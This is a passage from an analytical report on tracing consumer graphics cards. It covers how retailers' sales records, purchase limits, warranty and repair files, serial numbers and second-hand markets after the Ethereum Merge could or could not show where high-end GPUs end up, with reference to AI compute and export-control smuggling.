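The bank knows who paid but generally not what they bought. A $2,000 payment to an electronics chain could be for a graphics card or a television. Some corporate purchasing cards are an exception, because the shop can send item descriptions with the payment.

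For a sale at the counter, the shop knows the exact product but may have only a code for the buyer's bank card. If the code stays the same across purchases, the shop can tell that one bank card paid for six graphics cards without knowing who owns the bank card. A payment made with a phone normally uses a different number from the plastic card, so the same buyer can look like two people.

Some customers identify themselves after the purchase. Best Buy's *Privacy Hub* (2024) explains that the US chain may collect a driver's licence number when somebody returns a product, so a person who paid cash for a graphics card could lose their anonymity by returning it. Loyalty accounts are useful but imperfect, because one customer can have two and Best Buy merges them only if the customer phones.

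Records of marketplace sales are split between the marketplace and the outside seller. Newegg, a US online electronics retailer, tells its outside sellers that it is the "merchant of record", so it collects the sales tax and passes it to the state. Under Best Buy's *Marketplace Standard Terms*, the customer information it sends to sellers can include names, addresses and phone numbers. The marketplace can add up a customer's purchases from all its sellers, which an outside seller can't do because it sees only its own orders.

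### Does the till record the serial number?

Some shops record the serial numbers of graphics cards they sell. In *Lost a receipt with 2-year warranty*, a thread on the forum of the US computer chain Micro Center, a respondent tells a customer that a store can find an old receipt by name, phone number, e-mail address or the graphics card's serial number. Searching by serial number would work only if the store had linked that number to the sale.

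In the thread *MAJOR RED FLAG!!! Microcenter sold us a 3090 graphics card*, skabalino complained that Micro Center had sold a card with no serial number and then refused to honour the protection plan. If the complaint is accurate, Micro Center does not always check a card's label before selling it.

Online shops can scan a card's serial number when they pack an order, and they have reason to, because a dishonest customer might return an older or broken card in place of the one they bought. Newegg warns in *Returning an item* that it may reject a return if the serial number is missing or unreadable. This doesn't establish that Newegg stores every serial number with the buyer's name.

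Even when a sale is scanned correctly, the box may not contain a GPU. Tom's Hardware's *Dude, where's my GPU?* reports that Micro Center found 32 Zotac RTX 5090 boxes with no graphics card inside. One customer had taken home a box recorded as a $2,900 GPU and opened it to find backpacks.

### How shops enforce purchase limits

During shortages, many shops limit how many graphics cards each customer can buy. To enforce a limit across visits, a shop has to recognise returning customers, so these limits can produce better records than ordinary sales do.

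Micro Center had one of the stricter systems in 2021. Customers joined a virtual queue by scanning a code and entering a phone number. The store then picked people at random and texted them, and each had about ten minutes to claim a voucher. Staff confirmed in replies under *RTX 5090 & 5080 Launch FAQs* (JS_MC, 2025) that customers had to present a state-issued driving licence or identity card. After buying a card, a customer had to wait 30 days to buy another. A refund for a faulty card didn't restart the wait.

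JS_MC announced that Micro Center ended the lottery on 2 March 2022 and the 30-day limit on 1 April. For the RTX 5080 and 5090 launch in January 2025, the store again gave vouchers to people queuing outside and limited each customer to one card that day. It can enforce a one-day limit without keeping a lasting record of who bought what.

It is unclear whether a "customer" is a person or a household. In the forum thread *5080 and 5090*, one answer said that Micro Center generally allowed one new card per household every 30 days. A customer then asked whether he and his wife, who share an address, could each buy one. In *Why are some items labeled "Limit One Per Household"?*, a commenter below ryau had already suggested that couples could get round the rule by entering the shop separately.

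Other retailers give themselves more discretion. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Best Buy's right to set limits per person, per household, per order or on "any other basis". *Limit per person* (2016), on the New Zealand site of the retailer Harvey Norman, says the limits cover orders from the same account or credit card, and sometimes those with the same billing or delivery address. In the UK, the online shop CCL cut its limit from two graphics cards to one during the 2018 shortage and promised to cancel orders placed to get round it (Carver, *New Limit on Graphics Card Purchases*, 2018). Businesses that needed several cards could write to a separate sales team. A bulk buyer who did so would appear in CCL's business records instead of its consumer ones.

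| Seller | What identifies the customer | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Micro Center, 2021 | State identity document, phone number, household | 30 days |
| Micro Center, January 2025 | Voucher from the queue | Launch day |
| Best Buy | Person, household, order or another basis | Not specified in the clause |
| Newegg Shuffle | Customer account | Each draw |
| Harvey Norman, New Zealand | Account, credit card, sometimes address | Not specified |
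| Nvidia Verified Priority Access | Nvidia account older than a set date | One purchase per invitation |

The Newegg Shuffle is a lottery for the chance to buy scarce parts. Newegg brought it back in 2025 for two models of the RTX 5070 Ti, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Priority Access May Be Your Best Shot*.

None of these limits was designed to catch someone who slowly builds up a large collection. Under a rule of one card every 30 days, a customer can buy 13 cards in a year from one chain by buying on day 1, day 31 and so on up to day 361. A couple whom the shop treats as two customers could buy 26.

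Intel's employee shop counts each person's purchases over a full year. Intel's *Purchase Limit* shows employees how many products they have bought since January and how many more they may buy, with a maximum of five graphics cards. Intel can track this easily because it already knows who its employees are.

### Nvidia's Verified Priority Access

In 2022, Nvidia began a trial called Verified Priority Access, which tried to select buyers by how they used their PCs. Invited users received a personal link to buy one graphics card. In *Continuing The Verified Priority Access Trial Program*, Nvidia opened applications to people whose accounts dated from 15 November 2022 or earlier. The cutoff stopped resellers from creating hundreds of accounts after the announcement. Nvidia also planned to include cards from board partners and online shops.

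Nvidia's Verified Priority Access program returned in February 2025 for the company's own versions of the RTX 5080 and 5090, at list prices of $999 and $1,999. Applicants had to be in the United States and have an account created before 30 January, the day the cards went on sale (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia brings back scalper-beating Verified Priority Access program*). Nvidia said it would check their region, PC configuration, games and app usage, according to Dataconomy's *Want an RTX 5090* (2025). Nvidia didn't publish the full criteria.

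A history of playing games is harder to fake than a new e-mail address. The scheme also gave Nvidia an account linking a named buyer to a particular PC, which a chip maker rarely gets from a gaming card sale. But it covered only a limited number of cards, and an invited gamer could still resell the card the next day.

### Did the limits stop bulk buying?

There is little evidence either way, because retailers don't normally publish how many orders they block or how many buyers use several identities. During the shortage, a HotHardware journalist wrote in *Newegg Plays Games With Return Policy* that Micro Center's identity checks and Best Buy's in-person pickups were preferable to Newegg's practice of bundling scarce cards with other parts. This judgement was not based on a count of resellers.

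The forum posts from 2021 are mixed. One Micro Center customer noticed expensive cards staying on the shelves until late in the day, and sometimes for days. Another gave up on the shop and bought a card on eBay. The first report could mean that the limits were working, that supply had improved, or that prices were too high.

The purchase limits probably stopped one person from emptying a shelf in a single visit. But an organised buyer can pay friends or strangers to queue, so a limit mainly adds to that buyer's costs. It also makes the shop's records less useful for tracing GPUs, because each purchase is then under a different person's name.

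### Shops that restrict sales by residence or export

In 2025, a shop in Osaka put up a sign saying it would sell the RTX 5090 and 5080 only for use in Japan. PC Gamer's *A Japanese retailer is only selling RTX 5090 and RTX 5080 GPUs* pointed out that the shop didn't say how it would enforce this, and that a resident could buy a card for somebody else. The sign was in Chinese, according to TechSpot, so the shop was presumably addressing visitors from China. The full RTX 5090 isn't sold in China, and the Chinese version is about 29% slower by the measure that KEYT, a US broadcaster, used.

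Other Japanese shops had first tried refusing tax-free sales to tourists, but some tourists paid full price. Refusing tax-free sales also makes the cards harder to trace, because a Japanese shop has to check a visitor's passport for a tax-free sale and send a record of the purchase to the tax authorities, while a full-price cash sale requires no name.

These shops wanted to keep scarce stock for local customers, and the reports don't describe the rules as export controls. Micro Center's 2021 identity check also worked partly as a residence rule. Its Brooklyn store refused a student's passport because it showed no address, then refused a foreign driving licence because a US state hadn't issued it. The store may therefore have turned away someone who lived nearby.

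### How long shops may keep the data

European Union law and California law both let a shop keep purchase records for years, but they differ over what data it may collect and how it may use it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for each use of personal data and doesn't let a shop keep the data longer than that use requires. German law requires businesses to keep invoices for eight years, so a shop in Germany can't delete everything when the warranty ends. A customer can ask the shop to erase their data, but the shop may refuse for records it has to keep by law.

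The California Consumer Privacy Act also gives people the right to have their data deleted, with exceptions for legal duties and some internal uses. The law applies to larger businesses and to those that trade heavily in personal data, so it may not cover a small computer shop. A covered business has to tell customers how long it plans to keep each kind of data, or how it will decide. California's sales tax rules generally require sellers to keep their records for at least four years.

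California's Song-Beverly Credit Card Act generally bars a shop from demanding and recording a customer's address or phone number at the counter as a condition of accepting a credit card. In 2011, the state's supreme court ruled that this includes postcodes. The shop can still take an address when it needs one for delivery or installation.

| Question | EU, with Germany as the example | California |
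|---|---|---|
| Can the shop record a name at the till? | Yes, if it has a legal basis and needs the name | Often restricted for credit card sales |
| How long must it keep sales records? | Eight years for invoices | Generally at least four years for sales tax |
| Can the customer have the data deleted? | Yes, except for records the law requires and some other cases | Yes, if the law covers the shop and no exception applies |
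| Can an authority demand records? | Yes, with a legal power to do so | Yes, for example by subpoena or court order |

In the EU, a shop that kept an invoice for tax records would need a separate legal basis to pass the buyer's name to a voluntary chip registry. American shops have more freedom. Best Buy's policy, for example, allows it to disclose personal information in response to government requests as well as court orders, and to share purchase histories with social media companies to measure advertising.

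### Who bought more than ten high-end cards in a year?

A large chain could answer part of this question within days. Its staff would choose the product codes, collect a year of sales, subtract returns and group the remaining sales by account, bank card, phone number and address. The hypothetical buyer below bought 14 graphics cards from one chain.

| Purchases | Cards | What the chain can use to group them |
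|---|---|---|
| Online orders | 5 | Name, account, home address, code for a bank card |
| In shops, same bank card | 3 | The same code |
| In shops, by phone | 4 | A different code |
| In shops, cash | 2 | Nothing |

A search by account finds five GPUs. If the chain also matches the bank card's code, it finds eight, which is still below the threshold. The bank knows that the phone and the plastic card draw on the same bank account, so it could help an investigator raise the count to 12. That count would still exclude the two cash purchases and anything the buyer bought from another chain.

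Matching by address can make unrelated buyers look like one, since a student hall or a parcel-forwarding company can receive dozens of cards for different people. The chain also couldn't tell whether a genuine buyer of 12 cards was training AI models, building PCs for a school or reselling them. After a resale, any record would be with the second-hand seller or the new owner.

A US criminal case gives some idea of how much work such a search involves. In December 2025, the FBI arrested Brian Cole Jr., whom it accuses of placing two pipe bombs in Washington in January 2021. A prosecutor said investigators examined 233,000 purchases of the type of end cap used in the bombs (Michigan Public, *Pipe bomb suspect said he believed 2020 election was stolen*, 2025). Cole's bank records led them to purchases, some from 2019, at several chains, including Micro Center (The Spokesman-Review). They also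 had phone location data and a licence plate reading. Cole has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in February 2027 (ABC Audio, *Trial for alleged Jan. 6 pipe bomber set for February*, 2026).

The case suggests that authorities can search consumer purchase records on a large scale when the crime is serious enough. It doesn't show that shops keep such records for six years, because the FBI may have collected them soon after the bombs were found.

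Software accounts may be more useful than receipts for finding where the cards are now. In 2019, US investigators looking into illegal exports of rifle scopes asked a court to make Apple and Google identify the users of an app that worked with the scopes. They hoped to find owners in countries where the scopes weren't allowed, according to MacRumors (2019). The request could have exposed tens of thousands of people, according to Military Times' *The Department of Justice reportedly wants Apple and Google to fork over* (2019). Many of them had presumably bought their scopes legally. A similar request for everyone who runs Nvidia's app on an RTX 5090 would raise the same privacy objection, and it would miss owners who never installed the app.

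## Serial numbers, warranties and repairs

Board partners use a graphics card's serial number mainly to check whether a faulty card is still under warranty, so a repair file is more likely than a shop's receipt to list the number with the owner's name.

### What a serial number identifies

A graphics card's serial number identifies the finished board, including its chip, memory and cooler. Nvidia (2023) directs owners to find the number on a bar-coded sticker near the card's mounting bracket.

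Each GPU has its own UUID, a unique code that doesn't appear on any label, according to Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi, a monitoring program that comes with its drivers. A board with two GPUs has one serial number and two UUIDs, so a count of serial numbers can miss some GPUs.

Sales files, if they identify individual cards at all, use serial numbers, because a warehouse worker can scan one in a second, while reading a card's UUID requires installing the card and starting the computer. Matching sales files to data from software requires a computer that reports both numbers, and many gaming cards may not. Some do, since *Obtaining Nvidia GPU S/N via linux cli*, a 2020 thread with posts by royce, includes serial numbers reported by GeForce GTX 1080 cards, although a user in the forum thread *Nvidia gpu serial numbers* concluded from nvidia-smi output that GeForce cards never report one.

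The serial number often contains the date of manufacture. Gigabyte's *Warranty* and MSI's *How to check the status of my warranty?* explain that each company will work out the start of the warranty from the serial number if the owner has no proof of purchase. Owners who have compared labels believe that some brands encode the year and week, and others the year and month. The number can't reveal the buyer, because the factory assigns it before anyone buys the card.

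Anyone with a graphics card's serial number can look up part of the card's record. Gigabyte's site shows the warranty period without requiring an account, and MSI's requires only the serial number and a CAPTCHA. A police officer who found a card could therefore estimate its age within minutes, but would have to contact the board partner to find out who registered it or sent it for repair.

### From registration to replacement

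Suppose an animator in Denver buys a Gigabyte card from a local shop in April 2026. She registers it online and uploads the receipt, as Gigabyte requires. The company now has the card's serial number, the purchase date, the price, the shop's name and whatever contact details are in her account, but it may not have her address.

In January 2028, the card fails and she starts a return merchandise authorisation (RMA), the procedure for sending a faulty product back. Gigabyte can ask for the original receipt again, even though she has registered the card. She also has to give an address for the card's return, which is often how a board partner first learns where an owner is. The address is likely to be right because she wants her card back.

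Gigabyte may then replace the card with a new or refurbished one, serial number B. The repair file should link both numbers to the animator, but the shop's record, if it includes a serial number, still lists only A. If Gigabyte refurbishes A and uses it to settle a claim in Phoenix, the shop's record will still link A to the animator in a different city.

Other board partners collect the same information at different times. Asus's *Warranty Card* has spaces for the owner's name, telephone number, address and e-mail, the purchase date, the dealer's details and the serial number. Asus asks the owner to keep the card and may request it when the owner wants a repair, so until then the owner may have the most complete record of the sale.

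| Step | Asus | Gigabyte | Zotac, US terms of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After purchase | Owner fills in and keeps a paper form | Registration requires the receipt | Receipt sets the start of the warranty |
| Repair claim | Through the dealer first; Asus may ask for the form | Receipt, and further proof of identity if in doubt | RMA approval, receipt, US return address that isn't a P.O. box |
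| Replacement | New or reconditioned; Asus keeps the old card | New or refurbished | Same model, or one at least as fast |
| Cover after replacement | Rest of the term or three months, whichever is longer | Rest of the term or 90 days, whichever is longer | Rest of the original term |

When a warranty claim goes through a dealer, the board partner's records may not include the card's owner. In Switzerland, the online retailer Digitec Galaxus deals with manufacturers on the customer's behalf during the two-year statutory warranty, according to its *Details on the warranty score and return rate*. The board partner may then receive the faulty card from the retailer and send the replacement back there.

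### Who registers and who sends cards back?

Warranty terms show which buyers have a reason to register their cards, but not what share of buyers do. Gigabyte's standard warranty is the same with or without registration, and Intel doesn't require owners of its Arc cards to register for warranty service. Some companies offer longer cover to buyers who register. On its Hong Kong site, Gigabyte promises a fourth year for certain models, including versions of the RTX 4090, if the buyer registers within 30 days. Zotac sets the same deadline for extended warranties outside the US. Registrations therefore probably overrepresent expensive cards and careful owners.

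Warranty registrations also underrepresent bulk buyers. Gigabyte's *Graphics Card* limits the extended warranty to two cards of the same model per account within a year of purchase. Suppose Gigabyte sells 600 cards of one model to individuals, who register 40% of them, and 400 to ten bulk buyers, who take 40 each and register two. The bulk buyers have 40% of the cards but only 20 of the 260 registrations, or about 8%. Each would appear to own two cards, like an ordinary gamer, even though these buyers matter most to a search for concentrated computing power.

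The Swiss retailer Digitec Galaxus publishes the share of each brand's cards that lead to a warranty claim. Zhiye Liu's *Swiss Retailer Stats Reveal Which GPU Brand Has the Highest Failure Rates*, in Tom's Hardware, lists rates of 1.4% for Asus and MSI, 1.9% for Gigabyte and 2.1% for ASRock. It cautions that the data covers one retailer, which doesn't disclose how many cards it sells. At a rate of about 2%, repair files would contain 20 of every 1,000 cards sold, so they are a good source of recent addresses, but for only a small share of cards.

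The differences between brands' warranty claim rates may be mostly chance. According to HotHardware's *GPU And Motherboard Failure Rates At Swiss PC Store*, a brand needs only 300 sales in two years to appear in the figures. With 300 sales, a 2% rate is six claims, and two more would raise it to 2.7%.

PC Guide reported that customers returned 11.3% of Acer's graphics cards, although only 1.9% failed. Many of the other returned cards presumably worked but were no longer wanted. If a shop resells such a card, the first customer's registration will identify someone who owned it only briefly.

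Repair files also underrepresent cards in heavy commercial use. Gigabyte voids the warranty on ordinary graphics cards used for cryptocurrency mining or outside a desktop PC, and the second exclusion could cover a rack of gaming cards used for AI. PNY reserves the right to refuse returns because of mining farms and "data mining". Cards that run day and night may fail more often, but their owners have less reason to file a claim and more reason to hide how they used the card. Repair claims alone therefore can't show whether such use is rare or unreported.

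### The exposed repair files

In July 2024, the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus revealed that anyone could find repair documents from Zotac's US branch through Google. A viewer had searched for his own name and found his year-old claim, according to heise online's *Zotac breakdown*. The documents included invoices that customers had uploaded as proof of purchase, with names, home and e-mail addresses and some telephone numbers.

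Digital Trends counted more than 20,000 entries, including serial numbers and detailed repair records that could reveal a product's history. Landian News also mentioned invoices from Micro Center and the system integrator iBuyPower.

These files show that a board partner can hold a serial number together with a name and street address, and keep them for at least a year. But much of the information was in uploaded documents, so an analyst would have to extract and check it before matching it with other records. The number of entries also doesn't equal the number of graphics cards, because Zotac sells small PCs as well and one repair can produce several documents.

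MSI had a larger exposure the same month. Have I Been Pwned's *MSI Data Breach* (2025), an entry on a site that catalogues leaked data, lists 250,000 e-mail addresses from repair claims, with names, telephone numbers, postal addresses and the claims themselves. MSI replied that it had no evidence that anyone had accessed the data. Customers still have reason to worry about such files, because a burglar could use a list of the home addresses of people who own $2,000 graphics cards.

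### Estimating a total from serial numbers

If a factory numbers its cards 1, 2, 3 and so on, an outsider can estimate how many it has made from a handful of serial numbers. Allied statisticians used this method in the Second World War to estimate German tank production. The formula is:

N = m + m/k − 1

The formula N = m + m/k − 1 estimates the total, N, from the highest number seen, m, and the number of cards in the sample, k. Below m, m − k numbers are unseen, so the average gap before each observed number is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. This average is added to m on the assumption that the gap above m is about as large.

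Suppose an analyst finds cards numbered 212, 1,340, 2,075, 3,610 and 4,200. Then m is 4,200 and k is 5:

4,200 + 4,200/5 − 1 = 5,039

An estimate from five cards has a wide margin of error. If the factory had made 7,650 cards, there would still be about a 5% chance that all five serial numbers were 4,200 or lower. With 50 cards in the sample, the typical error for a total of this size falls from about 850 to about 100.

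The method fails when serial numbers don't form one continuous sequence. Suppose the factory starts each number with the year and week and restarts the count every Monday, so that card 4,200 from week 14 of 2026 becomes 261404200. If that is the highest number in a sample of five cards, the formula estimates that the factory made about 314 million. An analyst who knew the format could estimate each week separately, but would need several cards from every week. Random numbering is worse, because the formula then estimates the range the factory picks numbers from, regardless of how many cards it makes.

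The sample also has to be random, but repair files contain few recently made cards, which have had little time to fail. An estimate based on these files would therefore tend to be too low. Even a perfect estimate would only give the number of cards made, which the board partner already knows, and would not help to find any of them.

### Where the trace breaks

Cards taken abroad drop out of the repair records because warranties are regional. Asus's warranty applies in the country of purchase, MSI doesn't repair graphics cards across regions, and Zotac's US branch won't ship a repaired card outside the US. The owner of a US card in Shenzhen therefore has little reason to contact the board partner, so the records are least likely to include the cards a smuggling investigator would most want to find.

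Resale has a similar effect. Zotac's US warranty covers only the original purchaser. Nvidia applies the same rule to the DGX Spark, its small AI computer, and cancels the warranty if ownership changes. A second owner might file a claim with the first owner's receipt, which would seem to confirm that the first owner still has the product.

The board partner EVGA, which has since stopped making graphics cards, instead offered second-hand buyers a separate warranty, described in its *Graphics Cards*. When EVGA began to require registration for every repair, it still let second-hand owners register, according to PC Gamer's *EVGA removes ‘Guest RMA’ option, but still warrants second-hand purchases*. TechPowerUp noted that registration gave EVGA the new owner's name, address, telephone number and e-mail. A transferable warranty is one of the few arrangements that give a second owner a reason to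 update the manufacturer's record of who owns the card.

A serial number label can also be on the wrong hardware. Zotac may reject a card whose serial number or parts don't match its factory records, and Gigabyte refuses service if the number doesn't match the product. The companies can catch a mismatch this way only when somebody sends the card in.

Cards that workshops have taken apart are the hardest to trace. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* relayed a forum user's account of a factory that moved the chips and memory from gaming cards to new, smaller boards for AI work. The factory sold the empty boards and coolers second-hand, sometimes for less than $50. The serial number a shop recorded for a working RTX 4090 could therefore end up on a board with no GPU, while the chip ran under another number or none.

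Rebuilding can change the product as well as its label. An RTX 4090 normally has 24 GB of memory, but Tom's Hardware described kits that double this to 48 GB, which lets the card run larger AI models. TechRadar reported a similar conversion of RTX 5090s, based on a video that seemed to show large-scale production. Some rebuilt cards are later resold. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* found 48 GB versions on sale for about $2,700 to $5,500.

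These reports are good evidence that workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI, but not of how many cards they rebuild. Overclock3D reported in *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D* that large cloud platforms use modified cards "in high volumes", but gave no number. The chip's UUID might help to trace a rebuilt card, but only if it survived the move to a new board and somebody had recorded it beforehand.

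### Does refusing repairs deter smugglers?

Nvidia argues that smuggled hardware is less useful because the company won't service it. In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people with smuggling GPUs to China. *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (Maruccia) quotes the response of Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo, who said that data centres were too large and complex for smuggling to be easy and that "we do not provide any support or repairs for restricted products".

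The argument is strongest for large servers, where one failed part can take eight GPUs out of use and the operator may depend on the manufacturer for spare parts and technical help. An operator without a service contract has to keep more spares and find its own engineers, which raises the cost of every working GPU.

Operators have much less reason to use the warranty on gaming cards, because they can buy spares instead. If 2% fail, an operator with 1,000 cards needs about 20 spares. Even if constant use raised the failure rate to 10%, spares would add only about a tenth to the cost of the cards. Independent repairers can also fix some faulty cards, and these repairs don't appear in the board partner's records.

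Prices in China suggest that buyers will accept much larger extra costs. Tom's Hardware put the cost of converting an RTX 4090 to 48 GB at about $430. Adding the card's original list price of $1,599 gives a total of $2,029, but the converted cards sold for around $3,320, or 64% more. This comparison overstates the premium if workshops paid more than list price for the cards. Buyers still paid well over the original price for hardware that no board partner would repair.

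Epoch AI's estimate of the scale of smuggling is further evidence that refusing repairs didn't make the chips worthless to their buyers, though it may have kept the trade from growing larger.

According to Maruccia, Rizzo also claimed that Nvidia's export controls track all GPU transactions, including second-hand sales of older chips. This is hard to believe as stated, because a private sale normally creates no record at Nvidia, and a warranty that ends on resale gives the new owner no reason to report the sale.

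Refusing support may deprive Nvidia of information, since an operator who expects a refusal won't call. If an operator does call, Nvidia could still ask for the GPU's serial number before refusing. If that GPU had been sold to a company in Texas and the call came from Shenzhen, investigators would know which sale to examine first.

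## Second-hand cards after the end of Ethereum mining

In September 2022, Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, stopped paying people for computation, and millions of cards lost their main use. Board partners seldom learn that a card has a new owner, because many warranties end on resale.

### What changed on 15 September 2022

Until the Merge, Ethereum miners competed to guess a number. Whoever found it added the next block of transactions to the network's ledger and collected a reward, so a faster graphics card earned more. The Merge ended this contest. De Vries (2022), in *Cryptocurrencies on the road to sustainability*, explains that participants now lock up at least 32 Ether, the network's currency, and the software picks one of them at random to add each block. A larger deposit improves the odds of being picked, but a faster GPU no longer helps. Miners lost a combined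 income of about $22 million a day.

Cards could still mine smaller currencies, but they earned much less. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (2022), an RTX 3090 grossed about $2.80 a day before the Merge. Just afterwards, it grossed about $0.65 a day with the same mining software and used $0.80 of electricity. Mining a currency called Ergo directly might still have left a profit of $0.70 a day, but only until more miners switched to it.

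### How many cards were mining?

Nobody kept a list of mining cards, so outsiders estimate their number from the network's total speed:

number of cards = computing rate of the network ÷ computing rate of a typical card

Shareholders' consultants used similar reasoning in the dispute over Nvidia's mining revenue. The network's rate of guessing is fairly well known. McDonald (2021) explains in *Ethereum Emissions* that Ethereum adjusted the difficulty of the guessing so that a new block appeared about every 13 seconds. Dividing the expected number of guesses per block by that time gives the rate. De Vries put it at 871 trillion guesses per second on the day before the Merge.

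The typical card is harder to pin down. In benchmarks that miners submitted to a website, McDonald found a median power draw of 109 watts. He also estimated that benchmarked hardware made about 0.48 million guesses per second for each watt by the time of the Merge. Together these figures give:

109 × 0.48 million ≈ 52 million guesses per second per card

871 trillion ÷ 52 million ≈ 17 million cards

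Benchmarks probably favour newer cards, so the true average may have been lower. McDonald checked his efficiency figures against the names miners gave their machines on Nanopool, a service that combines many miners' work, because some names included the card model. He also checked them against hardware statistics from HiveOS, a program for managing mining machines. Both checks date from late 2021 and suggest that the cards were slower, and therefore more numerous, than his figures implied.

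| Basis of the estimate | Guesses per second per card | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, if every card were an RTX 3080 | 95 million | 9.5 million |
| McDonald's benchmarks | 52 million | 17 million |
| Tom's Hardware, mixed hardware | About 45 million | About 20 million |
| McDonald's Nanopool check | 41 million | 21 million |
| McDonald's HiveOS check | 37 million | 24 million |

The three rows based on McDonald are calculations from his figures, not totals he published. Some of the network's speed came from machines with chips built only for mining. One of these, the Jasminer X4, was as fast as about 50 typical cards, so even a modest number of such machines would lower these estimates.

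Miners' spending gives a partial check on the number of cards. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* divided the $15 billion by an average price of $1,056, which gives about 14.2 million cards bought between late 2020 and early 2022. Adding older cards that were still running could plausibly bring the total to around 20 million.

Hashnode's *What does the Ethereum Merge mean for the ETH mining industry* cites a consultant's estimate of 27 to 53 million cards. The upper end looks too high, because 53 million cards would have averaged about 16 million guesses per second each, slower than a 109-watt card with the typical efficiency of 2015.

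Most of these cards sat in machines with several others. On Nanopool, 31% of machines were slow enough to have had only one card, but they supplied only 3% of the pool's computing rate. Machines that typically held about six cards supplied most of the rest. A single private sale could therefore transfer a whole rig.

Mining also produced public records that showed roughly where the cards were. McDonald assigned 42% of blocks to a region, such as western Europe, using labels that mining services had written into the blocks, and another 48% using what he knew about the services' locations. These records don't cover a card after it stopped mining, and De Vries concluded that nobody can track former mining devices to their new use.

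### Other coins, storage and AI

The cards that kept mining are the easiest to count, because similar data is public for other currencies. Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023), in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*, converted those currencies' computing rates into Ethereum's units. They found that at least 41% of Ethereum's former computing rate had moved to other networks at the peak, and that at least 12% was still there more than five months later. By then, the same amount of computation earned about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid.

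If the cards that kept mining were typical, they numbered about 2.4 million, or 12% of 20 million. The actual number may be smaller, since owners had most reason to keep their fastest and most efficient cards running. Forecasts from the mining company Luxor were close to the measured share. In *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, Harper expected about 16% of the equipment to move to other currencies in the long run.

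Stored cards are much harder to count. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, estimated that as many as 20% to 30% of miners had shut down, according to The Block's *GPU miners left searching for profit post Merge* (2022). He gave the estimate within a day of the Merge, so it can't show whether those miners later sold their cards, restarted them or stored them.

A mining site's electricity use also doesn't show whether it still has graphics cards. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022) argues that most of the power Ethereum had used went to mining Bitcoin, which is done with specialised machines. A site could therefore draw as much power as before without containing any graphics cards.

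Some companies moved into AI. Kiffer and colleagues report that the mining firms Hut 8 and HIVE said they would use their GPUs for AI and other heavy computing, and that some owners rented out cards through online marketplaces. McDonald estimates that Hut 8 bought roughly 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs in 2021. Their planned rate was 1.6 trillion guesses per second, about 0.2% of the Ethereum network's total, so even a well-documented move like this accounts for very few of the cards.

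CoreWeave is the best-known former miner in AI. Mining once supplied 61% of its revenue, or $9.7 million, according to The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum*. But its later growth relied largely on new data-centre GPUs, so it is limited evidence of what happened to mining cards.

### When did miners sell?

The monthly figures in Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) suggest that much of the selling happened early. In May 2022, Tom's Hardware already thought that many miners were selling off their cards. The table shows its average price for one popular card and daily sales of all Nvidia RTX 30 and AMD RX 6000 cards. The daily figures are calculated from its monthly counts. The row for late September is the whole month minus the first two weeks, which Tom's Hardware's *A Close Look at GPU Prices Right Before the Ethereum Merge* covers.

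| Period in 2022 | Average RTX 3080 price | RTX 30 and RX 6000 cards sold per day |
|---|---|---|
| February | $1,440 | 389 |
| July | $696 | 273 |
| 1–14 September | $609 | 246 |
| 15–30 September | About $576 | 461 |
| October | $562 | 449 |
| November | $594 | 479 |

Daily sales nearly doubled after the Merge and stayed high, but about 88% of the RTX 3080's price fall between February and October had happened by August. Miners had known for months that the change was coming, and falling cryptocurrency prices had already cut their income. Nvidia's announcement of its RTX 40 cards in the second half of September also contributed to the later sales, and Tom's Hardware noted that much of that month's price drop came shortly afterwards.

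Prices then recovered a little, although Harper had predicted they would fall another 15% to 50% by the end of the year. By November, the RTX 3080's price was about 11% below its August level and rising. Tom's Hardware suggested that the surplus of high-end cards might have run out.

These figures are a better guide to prices than to the number of mining cards sold. They mix used cards with new ones, and in February many sellers were reselling new cards at a profit. Tom's Hardware also counted only about 18,500 sales of older cards in October, including the previous generation. At that pace, selling 20 million on eBay would have taken about 90 years. Most mining cards must have gone through other channels, been missed by the count, or stayed with their owners.

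### Used cards in 2026

Demand for AI has since affected different parts of the used market in different ways. Memory prices rose sharply from late 2025 as manufacturers shifted production towards AI data centres, which made new graphics cards more expensive. Used cards contain memory bought at the old prices, so they become a better deal. The effect should be strongest for cards with enough memory for AI work, such as the 24 GB RTX 3090. Workshops that convert RTX 4090s to 48 GB add to the demand.

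Old data-centre cards have become much cheaper. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running a large language model on discarded hardware, reports that the price of used Nvidia V100s fell from about $215 to between $50 and $60 in two years as large data centres retired them. The V100 dates from 2017, and many V100s are modules that don't fit an ordinary PC. The paper warns that prices could rise again if many organisations copied its approach.

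At $60 each, 100 V100s cost $6,000, less than two new high-end gaming cards can cost during a shortage. *DumpsterCluster* also describes the second-hand supply as less subject to export controls. That is true of the V100 mainly because it is slow by current standards, with a TPP of about 2,000, well below the 4,800 limit. US export rules apply to fast chips whether they are new or used.

### What each resale route records

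If a miner in Ohio sold a six-card rig in 2022, the sale could have left a detailed record or none at all, depending on how it was sold. The table shows what records each sales route usually leaves.

| Route | What the intermediary knows about the seller | What it knows about the buyer | Does it record serial numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online marketplace | Account, bank details, past sales | Account, payment, delivery address | Rarely, though a photo may show one |
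| Auction house or liquidator | Company or its insolvency administrator | Registered bidder, invoice, collection or delivery | Sometimes; a lot may just say "six mining rigs" |
| Refurbisher | Supplier, batch, price | Dealer or online customer | Often, to track tests and returns |
| Trade-in scheme | Name, contact details, payment | Often a refurbisher that takes cards in bulk | Often, to check the model |
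| Private cash sale | No intermediary; perhaps an old advert | No intermediary | No |

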